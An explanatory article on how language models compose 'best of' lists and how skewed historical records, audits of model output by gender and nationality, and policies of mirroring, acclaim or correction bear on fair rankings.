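# Generated "best of" lists and skewed historical base rates: mirroring, acclaim and correction

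## What is a generated ranking, and how does the past skew it?

A generated ranking is a list that a language model, a program trained to continue text, writes when someone asks for the "best", "greatest" or "most important" items of some kind, such as novels, scientists, guitarists or experts to interview. Newspapers, prize juries and encyclopaedists made such lists long before language models existed, but a model writes its list on demand, for one reader at a time, and usually without stating a method. The list also rests on the written record, and some groups had fewer chances to do the work, won less recognition for it and were written about less.

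A request for the ten greatest novelists might produce a list of Tolstoy, Dostoevsky, Dickens, Flaubert, Proust, Joyce, Kafka, Faulkner, Austen and Woolf. Eight of them are men, and all are European or North American. Some readers would accept this as a fair report of literary history. Others would ask why Murasaki Shikibu, Chinua Achebe and Toni Morrison are missing, and suspect that the list repeats old prejudices about who can write a great book. A reader who goes by sales would want Agatha Christie. These readers disagree partly about novels, but also about what "greatest" means and how far to trust the historical record.

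*Merit* is the quality a list claims to rank by, and nobody observes it directly. *Acclaim* is recorded approval, whether popular (sales, audience ratings) or critical (polls, prizes, scholarly lists), and it usually stands in for merit. A *base rate* is a group's share of some pool, such as the share of women among the published novelists of a period. A *reference distribution* is the set of group shares, in the population, the profession or an existing canon, against which someone compares a list. Two women in a list of ten may look low against one reference distribution and unremarkable against another, so a complaint about the number is incomplete until the critic names the comparison.

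### How a model writes a list

A conventional ranking program starts from a fixed set of candidates. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), gives the example of eight university applicants. The program adds up each applicant's school grade and two test scores, sorts the applicants by total and returns the top four for interview. Anyone who dislikes the result can inspect the pool, the formula and every score, including those of the four applicants who missed out.

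A language model normally does none of this. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given its training and the text so far. Names that often appeared near phrases like "greatest novelist" in the training text are likely, while a name that seldom appeared there has little chance, however good the books. Nobody has drawn up a pool of candidates, and the novelists left off the list have no scores to inspect.

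Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, looked inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, as they wrote three-item lists of cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step, the middle and later layers raised the scores of all the likely answers, including those already on the list. The late layers then lowered the scores of the used answers so that a new one could come next. The earlier answers helped both to prevent repetition and to promote the next answer, so the first names on a list may influence the rest. Yan and Jia analysed only lists whose three items were all correct, and a list of cities isn't ordered by merit, so their work explains how a model extends a list but not how it decides what is "greatest".

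Many current systems search the web first, which adds the pages they fetch to the prompt and makes the names on those pages more likely to appear in the list. A model may also write out some reasoning and compare more candidates than it finally names. The candidates still come from its memory or the search results, so an author missing from both is never considered.

### Who could do the work

A group's share can shrink at any of five stages between the population and a generated list: who could do the work, who did it, who won recognition for it, whom people wrote about, and whom the model names.

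The classic text on the earliest stage is *Why Have There Been No Great Women Artists?* (1971), on painting, by the art historian Linda Nochlin. She rejected two common feminist replies to the question in her title. The first was to rediscover forgotten women painters and argue for their merit, which she thought worthwhile but which left the question's assumptions unchallenged. The second was that women's art has its own kind of greatness, but she found no quality that women artists shared more with one another than with the men of their period. She began her own answer by conceding that, so far as anyone knows, there has been no woman equivalent of Michelangelo or Rembrandt, and that "no amount of manipulating the historical or critical evidence" will change that.

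Nochlin then attributed the gap to training. From the Renaissance until near the end of the nineteenth century, history painting ranked as the highest kind of art, and it required long study of the nude model, to which women had no access. The official academy in London still excluded women from life drawing in 1893, and when it later admitted them, the model had to be partly draped. In mid-nineteenth-century France there were a third as many women artists as men. None of the women had attended the École des Beaux-Arts, 7 percent had received a medal at the Salon (the official exhibition) and none had the Legion of Honour. Nochlin concluded that it was "institutionally impossible" for women to succeed on the same footing as men, whatever their talent. She compared women with aristocrats, who had plenty of leisure and education but produced hardly any major painters, and asked whether anyone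 would infer that noble families lack genius. Novel-writing was more open to women because they could learn to read and write at home. Nochlin used this to explain why literature had a Virginia Woolf and painting had no counterpart, though she admitted the explanation was oversimplified.

The essay helps to distinguish two problems that look alike in a finished list. *Recognition bias* means that work of equal merit receives less acclaim because of who made it. *Lost opportunity* means work that was never made because a group lacked training, money, time or permission. Someone who suspects recognition bias can search the archive for undervalued books and pictures, but lost opportunity leaves nothing there to find. Nochlin asked, "What if Picasso had been born a girl?" She doubted that his father, an art professor, would have pushed a daughter as hard. If he had not, there might be no canvases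 for a later critic to rediscover.

Nochlin attributed the absence of women among the greatest painters to lost opportunity, but she also said that many "very good" women remained too little studied, which is recognition bias. The distinction isn't entirely clean, because the art world that shut women out of life drawing also classed portraits, landscapes and still lifes, which women could paint, as minor genres. If that classification was partly prejudice, some of what looks like lost opportunity is recognition bias.

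### Who did it, and who won recognition

The share of women among novelists fell between 1850 and 1950, even as their legal and social position improved. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, studied about 104,000 works published between 1780 and 2007 and held in the HathiTrust Digital Library. According to figures Colyard reported in *Female Representation In Fiction Is WORSE Now Than In The 1800s*, women wrote about 50 percent of the English-language fiction of 1850 and only 25 percent of that of 1950. The researchers called this a "fairly stunning decline", according to the University of Illinois' *Women laugh, men chuckle, and other differences uncovered by algorithms* (2018). The historical share of women among novelists therefore depends on the year chosen. A list of ten novelists that matches the pool of 1850 would include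 five women, and one that matches the pool of 1950 would include two or three. The collection holds only books that libraries acquired and kept, so it is already a selection from what was published.

Writers can gain recognition through sales or prizes, and the two can favour different people. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) summarises work by the sociologist Marc Verboord on American, French and German literature between 1960 and 2009 as showing that women were better represented on bestseller lists than among the winners of literary prizes. This gap alone does not show that juries were biased, since bestselling and prizewinning novels are often different sorts of book. But a list of "great" novelists based on prizes will tend to include fewer women than one based on sales, even before anyone considers merit. Only 122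 people won the Nobel Prize in Literature between 1901 and 2025, so a modest bias among a few judges can decide who is on the most quoted list of all.

### Whom people wrote about

Researchers were ranking the famous by computer years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and their lists show how much skew the written record carries without any language model. Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, collected the 11,341 people who had articles in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia. They scored each person's fame with a Historical Popularity Index:

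HPI = ln L + ln L* + log₄ A + ln V − ln C

L is the number of language editions with an article on the person. L* is the effective number of editions, which falls when a few languages supply most of the page views. A is the number of years since birth. V is the number of page views outside the English edition, and C measures how much the views fluctuate over time, so that a brief burst of popularity counts for less. Anyone born less than 70 years before 2013 loses a further (70 − A)/7 points. The formula has no term for sex or for the quality of the person's work.

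The Toulouse research group Quantware keeps a copy of the resulting top 100 for people born up to 1950. It contains eight women: Cleopatra, Nefertiti, Joan of Arc, Mary, Sappho, Mary Magdalene, Elizabeth I and Anne Boleyn. Cleopatra ranks highest of them, at number 29. Sappho is the only woman included as a writer or artist, while the list includes Homer, Virgil, Dante, Shakespeare, Goethe and many other male writers.

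Yu and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia's editors lean English-speaking, Western, male and highly educated. Counting many languages removes some of this bias. The dataset has more than a thousand soccer players but only one American football player, O. J. Simpson, whose notoriety did not come purely from football. They also defended fame as a measure of achievement, using sports with hard records. Statistical models built largely on results explained 68 percent of the variation in the index among Formula One drivers, 63 percent among tennis players and 53 percent among chess players. Not all of that is achievement, since the models for tennis and chess also included the player's sex, and the one for drivers included whether the driver had died racing. Literature has no comparable record of results to check fame against.

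A second project used links instead of page views. *Interactions of Cultures and Top People of Wikipedia* treats each of 24 language editions as a network of articles and ranks people by PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, which scores an article highly when other high-scoring articles link to it. The average top 100 had 5.2 women. Switching to 2DRank, a variant that also takes account of outgoing links, has no apparent bearing on sex, but it roughly doubled the average to 10.1, partly because it ranks more singers and artists highly.

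The same lists were heavily Western, even though 11 of the 24 editions are in non-European languages. Each edition's list also leaned towards people from its own language area: 47 of the top 100 in the English edition were born in the United States or Britain, and 56 of the top 100 in the Hindi edition were born in India. Carl Linnaeus had the highest combined PageRank score across all editions, ahead of Jesus and Aristotle. He founded the modern naming of species, and a vast number of articles on plants and animals link to him, so a list can measure links accurately without measuring what its title describes.

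In Time's *Who's Biggest?*, Steven Skiena and Charles Ward conceded much the same about another ranking of historical figures, which they computed from the English Wikipedia. They said it mainly captured the interests of the Western, English-speaking community and that few women came near the top. Smithsonian magazine observed that their idea of significance depended less on achievement than on how vividly a person stays in collective memory.

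### Whom the model names

Language models learn from this same record. The developers of OLMo, a family of models, have published its training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in the text's 7.4 trillion tokens, then asked the model which item in a pair was more popular. For people, the larger version's answers had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the counts, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts.

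The figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because Mozafari and colleagues sampled only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned people, and those two groups are easy to tell apart. Among the most mentioned people alone, who would fill any list of the greatest, the correlation was 0.60, which is still substantial but leaves room for other influences. The question was also about popularity, and a model can rate people as popular without ranking them as the best.

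*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) bears on whether fame affects models' other judgments. It uses multiple-choice questions in which all three wrong answers are more famous than the right one. In every model family, more popular choices were less likely to be correct, with average correlations from −0.76 to −0.95. Much of this follows from the design, because any mistake on such questions means choosing a more famous answer, so even a model that guessed at random would show a negative correlation. Evidence about "best of" lists has to come from asking models to produce them, as the audits of model lists do.

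### A pool of 100 authors

A small invented example makes policies easier to compare. A population is split evenly between groups A and B. Its literary record contains 100 authors, 80 from A and 20 from B, and a reader asks a model for the ten best authors.

Several histories could have produced that pool. In one, only a quarter as many people from B as from A ever had the chance to write, and everyone who wrote entered the record, so the gap is purely lost opportunity. In another, 80 people from each group wrote equally good books, but publishers, critics and librarians let 60 of the B authors drop out of the record, so the gap is purely recognition bias. In a third, B's members were half as likely to write and, having written, half as likely to enter the record, which again leaves a quarter as many. All three histories end with the same 80 and 20, so nobody can work out from the counts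 which one happened. A single list cannot settle it either, because ten names drawn at random from the pool would include two from B on average, but about one draw in ten would include none.

People who disagree about how to fill the ten places tend to favour one of three policies. A model could mirror the past by matching the shares in the recorded pool, which gives eight places to A and two to B. It could follow acclaim by choosing the ten authors with the most recorded approval, whatever their group, so the split depends on how critics and readers treated each group. Or it could correct for known bias, either by raising its estimates of authors whom the record undervalues or by applying a representation floor, a rule that at least a set share of the list must come from B.

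## What do language models put on their lists now?

Researchers audit generated rankings by giving a model the same kind of request many times in varied wording, counting the names, and comparing each group's share with a reference distribution. An audit can show who appears on a model's lists and how much the lists change between answers, but not whether the people on them deserve their places.

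### The same few names

In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest writer?" They used fifteen professions, five adjectives (greatest, most influential, most important, most famous and most impactful) and ten languages, and asked each model each question five times. This gave 11,250 answers, or 750 for each profession. GPT-4o translated the answers into English, and another program picked out every person mentioned. The questions asked for one person, but the average answer named 5.8, so many were in effect short lists.

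For every profession, one person appeared in more than two thirds of the answers. Alan Turing was in 96.4 percent of those about computer scientists, Adam Smith in 96.3 percent of those about economists and Leonardo da Vinci in 93.2 percent of those about artists. The next names could be well behind: John von Neumann, second among computer scientists, was in 48.5 percent. Goethals and Rhue measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

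G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here xᵢ is the number of mentions person i gets, n is the number of different people and μ is the average number of mentions. The coefficient is 0 if everyone gets the same number of mentions and approaches 1 if one person gets nearly all of them. For example, four people with 97, 1, 1 and 1 mentions have a coefficient of 0.72. All fifteen professions scored above 0.70. The measure excludes the far larger number of people whom a model never named.

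The leading names hardly changed with the language of the question. Isaac Newton came first among mathematicians and Shakespeare among writers in all ten languages. The top political figure varied more. Gandhi led in most languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. The range of less frequent names depended more on the field. The models named 384 different poets and 365 different writers, but only 97 physicists and 85 economists.

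The adjective also made only a slight difference, with "greatest" drawing 6.2 names per answer and "most famous" drawing 5.2. This suggests that the models did not distinguish sharply between greatness and fame, although people often don't either. Goethals and Rhue did not ask people the same questions, so their audit can't show whether the models agree with one another more than people would.

They also did not count the names by gender or nationality, but their results show that answers can concentrate on a few people without concentrating on men. Marie Curie was the chemist named most often, appearing in 67.9 percent of the answers. Grace Hopper and Ada Lovelace were among the ten computer scientists named most often, each appearing in about a third.

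Longer lists of books show a similar pattern. In *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Llama models for between 5 and 100 books at a time. Some prompts asked just for books, while others asked for "fiction", "classic" books or books from the "literary canon", the "Western literary canon" or the "global literary canon". The models returned 30,302 title-author pairs, covering 2,238 titles and 1,347 authors. Titles appeared 13.5 times on average, but the median title appeared only twice, so a small number of books took most of the places. Each of the four models listed *Pride and Prejudice* more often than any other title.

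*Making a List of 50 Lesbian Film Titles* describes 25 separate chats, with the memory function off, in which its author asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, for 50 lesbian films. The lists contain 1,253 mentions of 256 films, and 17 films account for 33 percent of the mentions. If all 25 lists had been identical, with no film repeated within a list, any 17 films would have filled 17 of every 50 places, or 34 percent. The 17 films therefore appeared on nearly every list, while many of the other places changed from chat to chat, and 123 films came up only once. *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* appeared 31 times in 25 lists, because the model sometimes included a film more than once in the same list. All 17 films date from 2019 or earlier, and ten are wholly or mainly American.

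Most of these film lists cited sources, most often Wikipedia, Reddit and the fashion magazine Harper's Bazaar. Harper's Bazaar had published its own list of the 50 best lesbian films in April 2025, with a title that shares most of the prompt's words, including the number. The project suggests this match as a possible reason the magazine was cited so often. If that is right, a single article can shape the canon that a model presents when it searches the web. *Who Gets Named (2026)* reports that, in models that answer from web pages, the type of page cited predicts whether the answer names individuals.

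Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested what 36 models knew, without searching the web, about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. A separate model graded each answer and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the question had not given away. On average, 40 percent of the models earned credit on a working researcher, 12 percent on a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad and 92 percent on a named machine-learning method. For Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners, the figure was close to 100 percent.

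Citation counts explained only about a fifth of the differences in recognition. Li and Shi conclude that recognition goes to work with a distinctive name, and to people through such work. This would favour someone like Turing, whose name is on a test, a theoretical machine and a prize. It would count against members of large teams. The people listed as authors on GPT-5's system card, the technical report that OpenAI published with the model, earned credit from only 9 percent. Being known is necessary for getting onto a list but does not guarantee a place, and Li and Shi did not ask for lists.

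### Mostly Western answers

The writers in Toro Isaza and Kopp's collection have 79 nationalities among them, but 52 percent of the writers are American and 20 percent are British. All the prompts were in English and all four models came from American companies, which may partly explain this. Asking for a "global" canon made little difference. The share of writers with at least one nationality from outside the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia rose from 14 percent for "literary canon" to 20 percent for "global literary canon", but Americans and Britons still made up more than 60 percent.

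Only two of the ten most frequent titles under the global prompt, *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, came from outside Europe and the United States. This is some of the clearest evidence of a fault in the lists, because the prompt explicitly asked for a global canon. A default towards English-language books is defensible when an English speaker asks only for the "best" ones.

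Americans are the majority of the authors listed, but most of them appear rarely. Americans ranked 22nd among the nationalities in average mentions per author. Colombians were only 0.3 percent of authors but had many mentions each, presumably because of Gabriel García Márquez. Three of the ten most frequent titles across all prompts are American, and four are British. A request for five books may therefore produce a less American list than a request for a hundred.

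The bias is also strong in music. For *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, for the "Top 100" bands, solo musicians, singers, instrumentalists and composers, then for each performer's country. Most performers came from Western countries, especially the United States, while Asia and Africa were almost absent. Composers were more often European. Prompts in Spanish produced slightly more performers from Spain and South America, and prompts in Chinese only slightly more from China. Kruspe published these results as maps without percentages, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. She also points out that users may expect such an answer when they ask for a Top 100. If so, a list that seems biased could accurately reflect what is popular among the people asking.

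The largest audit of places used forced choices instead of written lists. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" For each of many topics, they compared every pair of 197 countries twice, reversing the order the second time. A country gained a point for each rival it beat both times and lost a point for each that beat it both times. France came top for artistic people and for bread. When the question was where people are "smarter", high-income countries scored best, most African countries scored worst and Chad came last.

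Kerche and colleagues attribute such results partly to how much English text exists about each place. People have written far more in English about the baguette than about kisra, a Sudanese flatbread. The rankings also depend partly on the scoring rule, because the model's choices were sometimes inconsistent. It could pick A over B and B over C, but then C over A. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and several countries. This format was more cautious, but the countries were still all rich and mostly Western.

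The University of Oxford's headline, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), goes further than this evidence. Showing that a model amplifies a bias would require comparing its answers with the bias already in its training text, which OpenAI has not published. But *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) also found a general preference for rich Western countries, in an audit of 1.9 billion data points across several models and tasks. Larger models showed stronger biases, and prompts in Chinese or Russian did not reduce the preference for the West.

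### Four reference distributions for one set of books

It is less clear whether the book lists favour men. Women make up 41 percent of the authors listed in Toro Isaza and Kopp's study and men 58 percent, but these figures count each author once. The models mentioned the average man 1.6 times as often as the average woman, so women received about three in ten mentions. The share of mentions is closer to what a user sees, because popular authors appear on many lists.

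Toro Isaza and Kopp discuss four candidates for a fair reference distribution: existing lists of the literary canon, the publishing industry, the population, and equal shares for every group. Their examples of a canon come from two conservative American defenders of the Western tradition, William Bennett in 1984 and Harold Bloom in 1994. The table compares the models' lists with each candidate. The equal shares are calculated from the number of groups, and "higher" means that a group has a larger share of the models' lists than of the reference.

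| Reference distribution | Women (41% of listed authors) | Americans (52% of listed authors) | White authors (77% of listed Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing canons | 4–16%: higher | 34% in Bloom's canon: higher | 96–97% of all authors: lower |
| Publishing | About 10% before 1900: higher | 52% of book registrations: equal | 89% of American publishing in 2018: lower |
| Population | 49.6% of the world: lower | About 4% of the world: higher | 58% of Americans: higher |
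| Equal shares | 50% with two genders: lower; 33% with three: higher | 1.3% with 79 nationalities: higher | 14% with seven groups: higher |

Whether women are overrepresented depends on the reference used. The lists have a far higher share of women than Bloom's or Bennett's canon, but a lower share than the population. If the reference is an equal share for each gender, the answer depends on how many genders are counted. White authors make up a smaller share of the listed Americans than of American publishing, but a larger share than white people do of the American population. Britons, whom the table leaves out, make up 20 percent of the listed authors but account for only 3 percent of registered books, so a list can match publishing for one nationality and differ widely from it for another.

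Even within a single row, the conclusion depends on the choice of base rate. The figure of 10 percent for women before 1900 covers published authors in general, but Underwood and colleagues found that women wrote about half of the English-language fiction of 1850. Compared with that share, 41 percent is low. The 10 percent figure comes from a 2023 NPR article headlined "Women now dominate the book business", so the lists would probably also look too male compared with publishing today.

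A gap between a list and the population can reflect lost opportunity, recognition bias and anything the model adds. Comparing the list with published novelists removes much of the effect of lost opportunity, since they all managed to publish. Comparing it with an existing canon also removes much of the effect of recognition bias, because critics have already made their selection. The closer the reference group is to the finished list, the fairer the model will tend to look, even if the list is the same.

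### Do lists of scholars favour men?

Audits of the scholars that language models recommend have reached three different conclusions. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit of recommended physicists by Barolo and colleagues (2025) found too many men and too many scholars who were White, senior, highly cited or from a few parts of the world.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no such bias. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields (machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing). They compared the scholars with a "real" list of 50 they had compiled from citation counts and expert screening. The shares of men, White scholars and scholars from developed countries did not differ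 significantly between the models' lists and the "real" one. Scholars from developing countries had a slightly, but not significantly, larger share on the models' lists.

This is weak evidence that the models were unbiased. If one list of 50 has five women and another has ten, the difference is not statistically significant, so a comparison of this size can miss a large gap. The models were also poor at the task. The share of recommended papers that counted as correct was 20 percent for Claude, 15 percent for GPT-4o and 3 percent for GLM-4.

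Tian and colleagues compared the models' lists with a list of highly cited people. They report that the gender shares were almost identical and that men dominated both. The models could still list too many men relative to the whole field. Suppose that women are 25 percent of the scholars in a field but 10 percent of its most cited. A generated list with 10 percent women would match the share among the most cited but have less than half the share in the field.

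The choice of baseline doesn't explain the third answer as easily. In *Evaluating the Gender Bias of Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production*, Hermán, Kovács and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write short literature reviews on 497 topics, with at least 20 references each, and repeated every prompt ten times. They compared the share of women among the cited authors with the share in OpenAlex, a database of more than 250 million publications. GPT-4o's share was larger in the physical, health and life sciences and not significantly different in the social sciences, although the researchers had expected too few women. GPT-4o tended to cite recent papers, and more women publish now than in the past, but recency did not fully explain the gap.

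However, 82 to 91 percent of the references matched no paper in the database. Some of these may have been real, since Hermán and colleagues had left out papers with fewer than two citations and matched references automatically, but most of the authorship they measured was probably invented. The larger share of women still remained when they looked only at references that matched real papers.

Filling a bibliography also differs from naming a field's leading scholars, because a bibliography has room for hundreds of little-known authors, whereas a list of leading scholars draws on the few most famous. Women may do better among the many names that a model mentions occasionally than among the few it mentions constantly. The novels fit this explanation, since women made up a larger share of the distinct authors than of the mentions. But nobody has yet tested it by asking the same models for both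 kinds of list in the same fields.

### What changes the names

In the largest of these audits of scholars, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues asked 43 models for one, five or ten scholars in six disciplines. The prompt, in English, German or Spanish, told the model that it was either a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries, and 86 percent of these produced usable lists. Their measures came from a benchmark that Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) introduced in an earlier paper.

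The audit checked the lists against a database of 6.7 million scholars. *Factuality* is the share of listed items that exist and meet the stated condition. *Parity* is how closely the group shares in a list match a chosen reference distribution, in this case the shares in the database. *Diversity* is how evenly a list covers the groups, whatever their shares in the reference distribution. A list with equal numbers of men and women has high diversity but low parity if the reference distribution is 80 percent male.

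For each measure, they estimated ω² (omega squared), the share of the variation between answers that a factor accounts for, corrected for the number of values the factor can take. The table gives their estimates for five measures.

| Measure | List length | Location in the prompt | Language | Role | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender parity | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ethnic parity | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
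| Gender diversity | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ethnic diversity | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Diversity of countries | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Language and role made almost no difference. Location mattered most for the diversity of ethnicities and countries. Prompts set in Japan produced the narrowest range of both, along with the most cited scholars. Some of this may be reasonable, since a student in Japan may want an adviser there, but the prompt didn't specify whether to look locally. The effect of list length on gender parity is mostly arithmetic. A list with one name is entirely male or entirely female, so it cannot match the gender shares of a field, while a list of ten can come closer even if the model chooses in the same way.

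The choice of model had little effect on who appeared on the list but a considerable effect on whether the list was usable. Larger models and those with a reasoning mode were more factual but not comparably more representative. Longer lists were less accurate. When the request went from one scholar to ten, the share of real scholars who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points. The factors studied left 76 percent of the variation in gender parity unexplained, so two answers could differ widely even when those factors were the same.

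The language a model writes in may still matter. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria which gender they associated with 22 occupational and domestic roles. Eight models gave similar associations when asked directly, but when they wrote media content in major local languages, it skewed substantially more male than the survey. Outside the United States, the shift was much smaller in English and not statistically significant. The findings suggest that a model can describe a pattern correctly when asked and still depart from it when writing. They don't contradict the audit of scholars, because the models weren't asked to list real people, but that audit covered only three European languages.

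### How far the results apply to newer models

The evidence about "best of" lists comes mainly from old models that developers have since replaced. Among the audited models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral all date from 2024 or earlier. The 43 models in the scholar audit include some from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the film lists came from GPT-5, also released in 2025. Li and Shi's tests of recognition and Kazemi and colleagues' tests of gender associations are more recent, but neither measures "best of" lists.

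Concentration on a few names is the finding most likely to hold for current models. It appeared for professions, novels and films, in models from several companies, and in both single answers and long lists. The direction of gender skew is much harder to predict, because audits found different directions even for models of the same generation. Web search makes both predictions less certain, because it can change a list even when the model stays the same.

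## Should a list mirror the distribution of the past?

A list mirrors the past if each group's share of the list matches its share of some historical record. For example, a list with eight places for group A and two for group B would match the pool of 100 authors. Mirroring is appealing largely because anyone can check the result by counting.

### The case for mirroring

Many people learn history partly from lists. A pupil who asks for ten leading French painters of the 1850s and gets five men and five women may conclude that women then had much the same chances as men. But none of the women had attended the École des Beaux-Arts, and the balanced list would hide the exclusion that Nochlin described.

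A false picture of past opportunity can also distort how people see the present. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that when people ignore past discrimination, they more easily put today's gaps down to innate differences between groups. They were criticising the treatment of all groups alike in every context, but the point also applies to lists. If women seem always to have had a fair chance, their smaller numbers in some fields today look like a matter of talent. A mirrored list without explanation has a similar weakness, because a reader who sees eight names from A and two from B may also put the gap down to talent.

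The case is even stronger when the alteration is undisclosed. An editor who wants more women in an anthology can explain the choice in a signed preface. A model's list usually comes with no stated method, so readers can't tell that anyone has changed the shares. One developer's decision also affects every user at once.

Mirroring also requires less judgment from the developer. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, separates verifiable facts from contested empirical questions and from value-laden questions, for which it seeks no factual answer. A developer who mirrors the past needs only figures such as the share of women among the published novelists of 1850, which is close to a verifiable fact. Correcting the list also requires a judgment about how many great novels women would have written with equal schooling and money, which is contested at best.

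Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, put part of this argument into mathematics. They wrote the test after Google's Gemini drew people of colour in Nazi uniforms. Its factual questions come from 19 American statistics, such as which group has the highest employment rate. For these, Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how evenly a model can spread its answers over the groups. If a model answers a share *a* of questions with *k* options correctly, its evenness, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

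g(a) = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

With two options, a model that is right 80 percent of the time can have an evenness of up to 0.72, and one that is always right has an evenness of 0. So when a question has one correct answer, variety for its own sake reduces accuracy.

### A sample and a selection of extremes

A request for the ten greatest novelists has no answer key. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions about the world as it is from questions about the world as it should be, and note that many fairness tests don't specify which kind they use. "Greatest" is similarly ambiguous. To argue for mirroring is to treat the request as a question about who wrote in the past, but most people who ask it want to know whose books are best.

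Drawing a sample and choosing the best are different tasks. A sample should resemble its pool, as the people in an opinion poll should resemble the voters. A "best of" list picks the top of the pool, and no group is automatically owed a share of the places. Group B's 20 percent share of the pool is no reason to include or exclude any particular author. Huang and colleagues apply the same principle in the other half of their test, where a model has to choose between described individuals and should not base its choice on group statistics.

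Suppose that merit has the same distribution in both groups. Every author then has the same chance of being among the best ten, and B can expect 10 × 20/100 = 2 places. But two is only an average. The chance that B gets no place at all is

P(no B) = 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

The first fraction is the chance that the best author comes from A. The next is the chance that the second-best does too, now that 79 of the remaining 99 authors are from A, and so on for ten places. An unbiased list would therefore leave B out about 9.5 percent of the time. It would have exactly two B authors only 32 percent of the time, and four or more 11 percent of the time. If the best ten include four B authors, a rule requiring exactly two would replace two of them with A authors of less merit, so mirroring can hurt the group that people expect it to protect.

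One list without B authors therefore proves little. Asking the same question again adds less than it seems to, since a perfect judge would return the same ten names. Absence from lists on many different subjects is far better evidence. If poets, chemists and guitarists each had a separate pool of 100 people, 20 of them from B, and the groups had equal merit, B would be missing from all three lists less than one time in a thousand. When B is missing from every answer in a large audit, chance is not a serious explanation. The cause could still be the model, the record it learned from or lost opportunity.

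Selecting extremes also magnifies small differences. Suppose measured merit follows a bell curve in each group, with B's half a standard deviation lower, either because B's authors had worse training or because critics marked them down. B would have 20 percent of the pool, but only about 14 percent of the top fifty and 9 percent of the top ten. A very low share at the top can come from a modest gap or a modest prejudice, and the share alone doesn't show which.

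### When the likeliest answer wins every time

Someone who wants a mirrored list may not get one from a model whose developer leaves it alone. Suppose a model has learned to give an 80 percent probability to a great author coming from A, and users ask it for one name. If it always gives its most likely answer, and that answer is an A author, then 100 percent of users get an A author, rather than 80 percent.

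This amplification can happen simply because a system aims to be right. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) explains this with a viewer who chooses romance films 70 percent of the time and action films 30 percent. A program that always guesses romance, and so leaves out action entirely, is right 70 percent of the time. One that guesses in proportion to the viewer's choices is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. With shares of 80 and 20, the figures are 80 and 68 percent.

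Language models often behave like this even when instructed not to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it described the distribution correctly when asked. Newer models varied on the same task. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77 percent of calls, which is fairly close to the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that most general-purpose models describe a population's behaviour more accurately than they simulate it.

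Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual shares. A score of 0 is a perfect match. For the open model OLMo 2, the average error was 0.24 before this training and rose at each stage, to 0.44 at the end.

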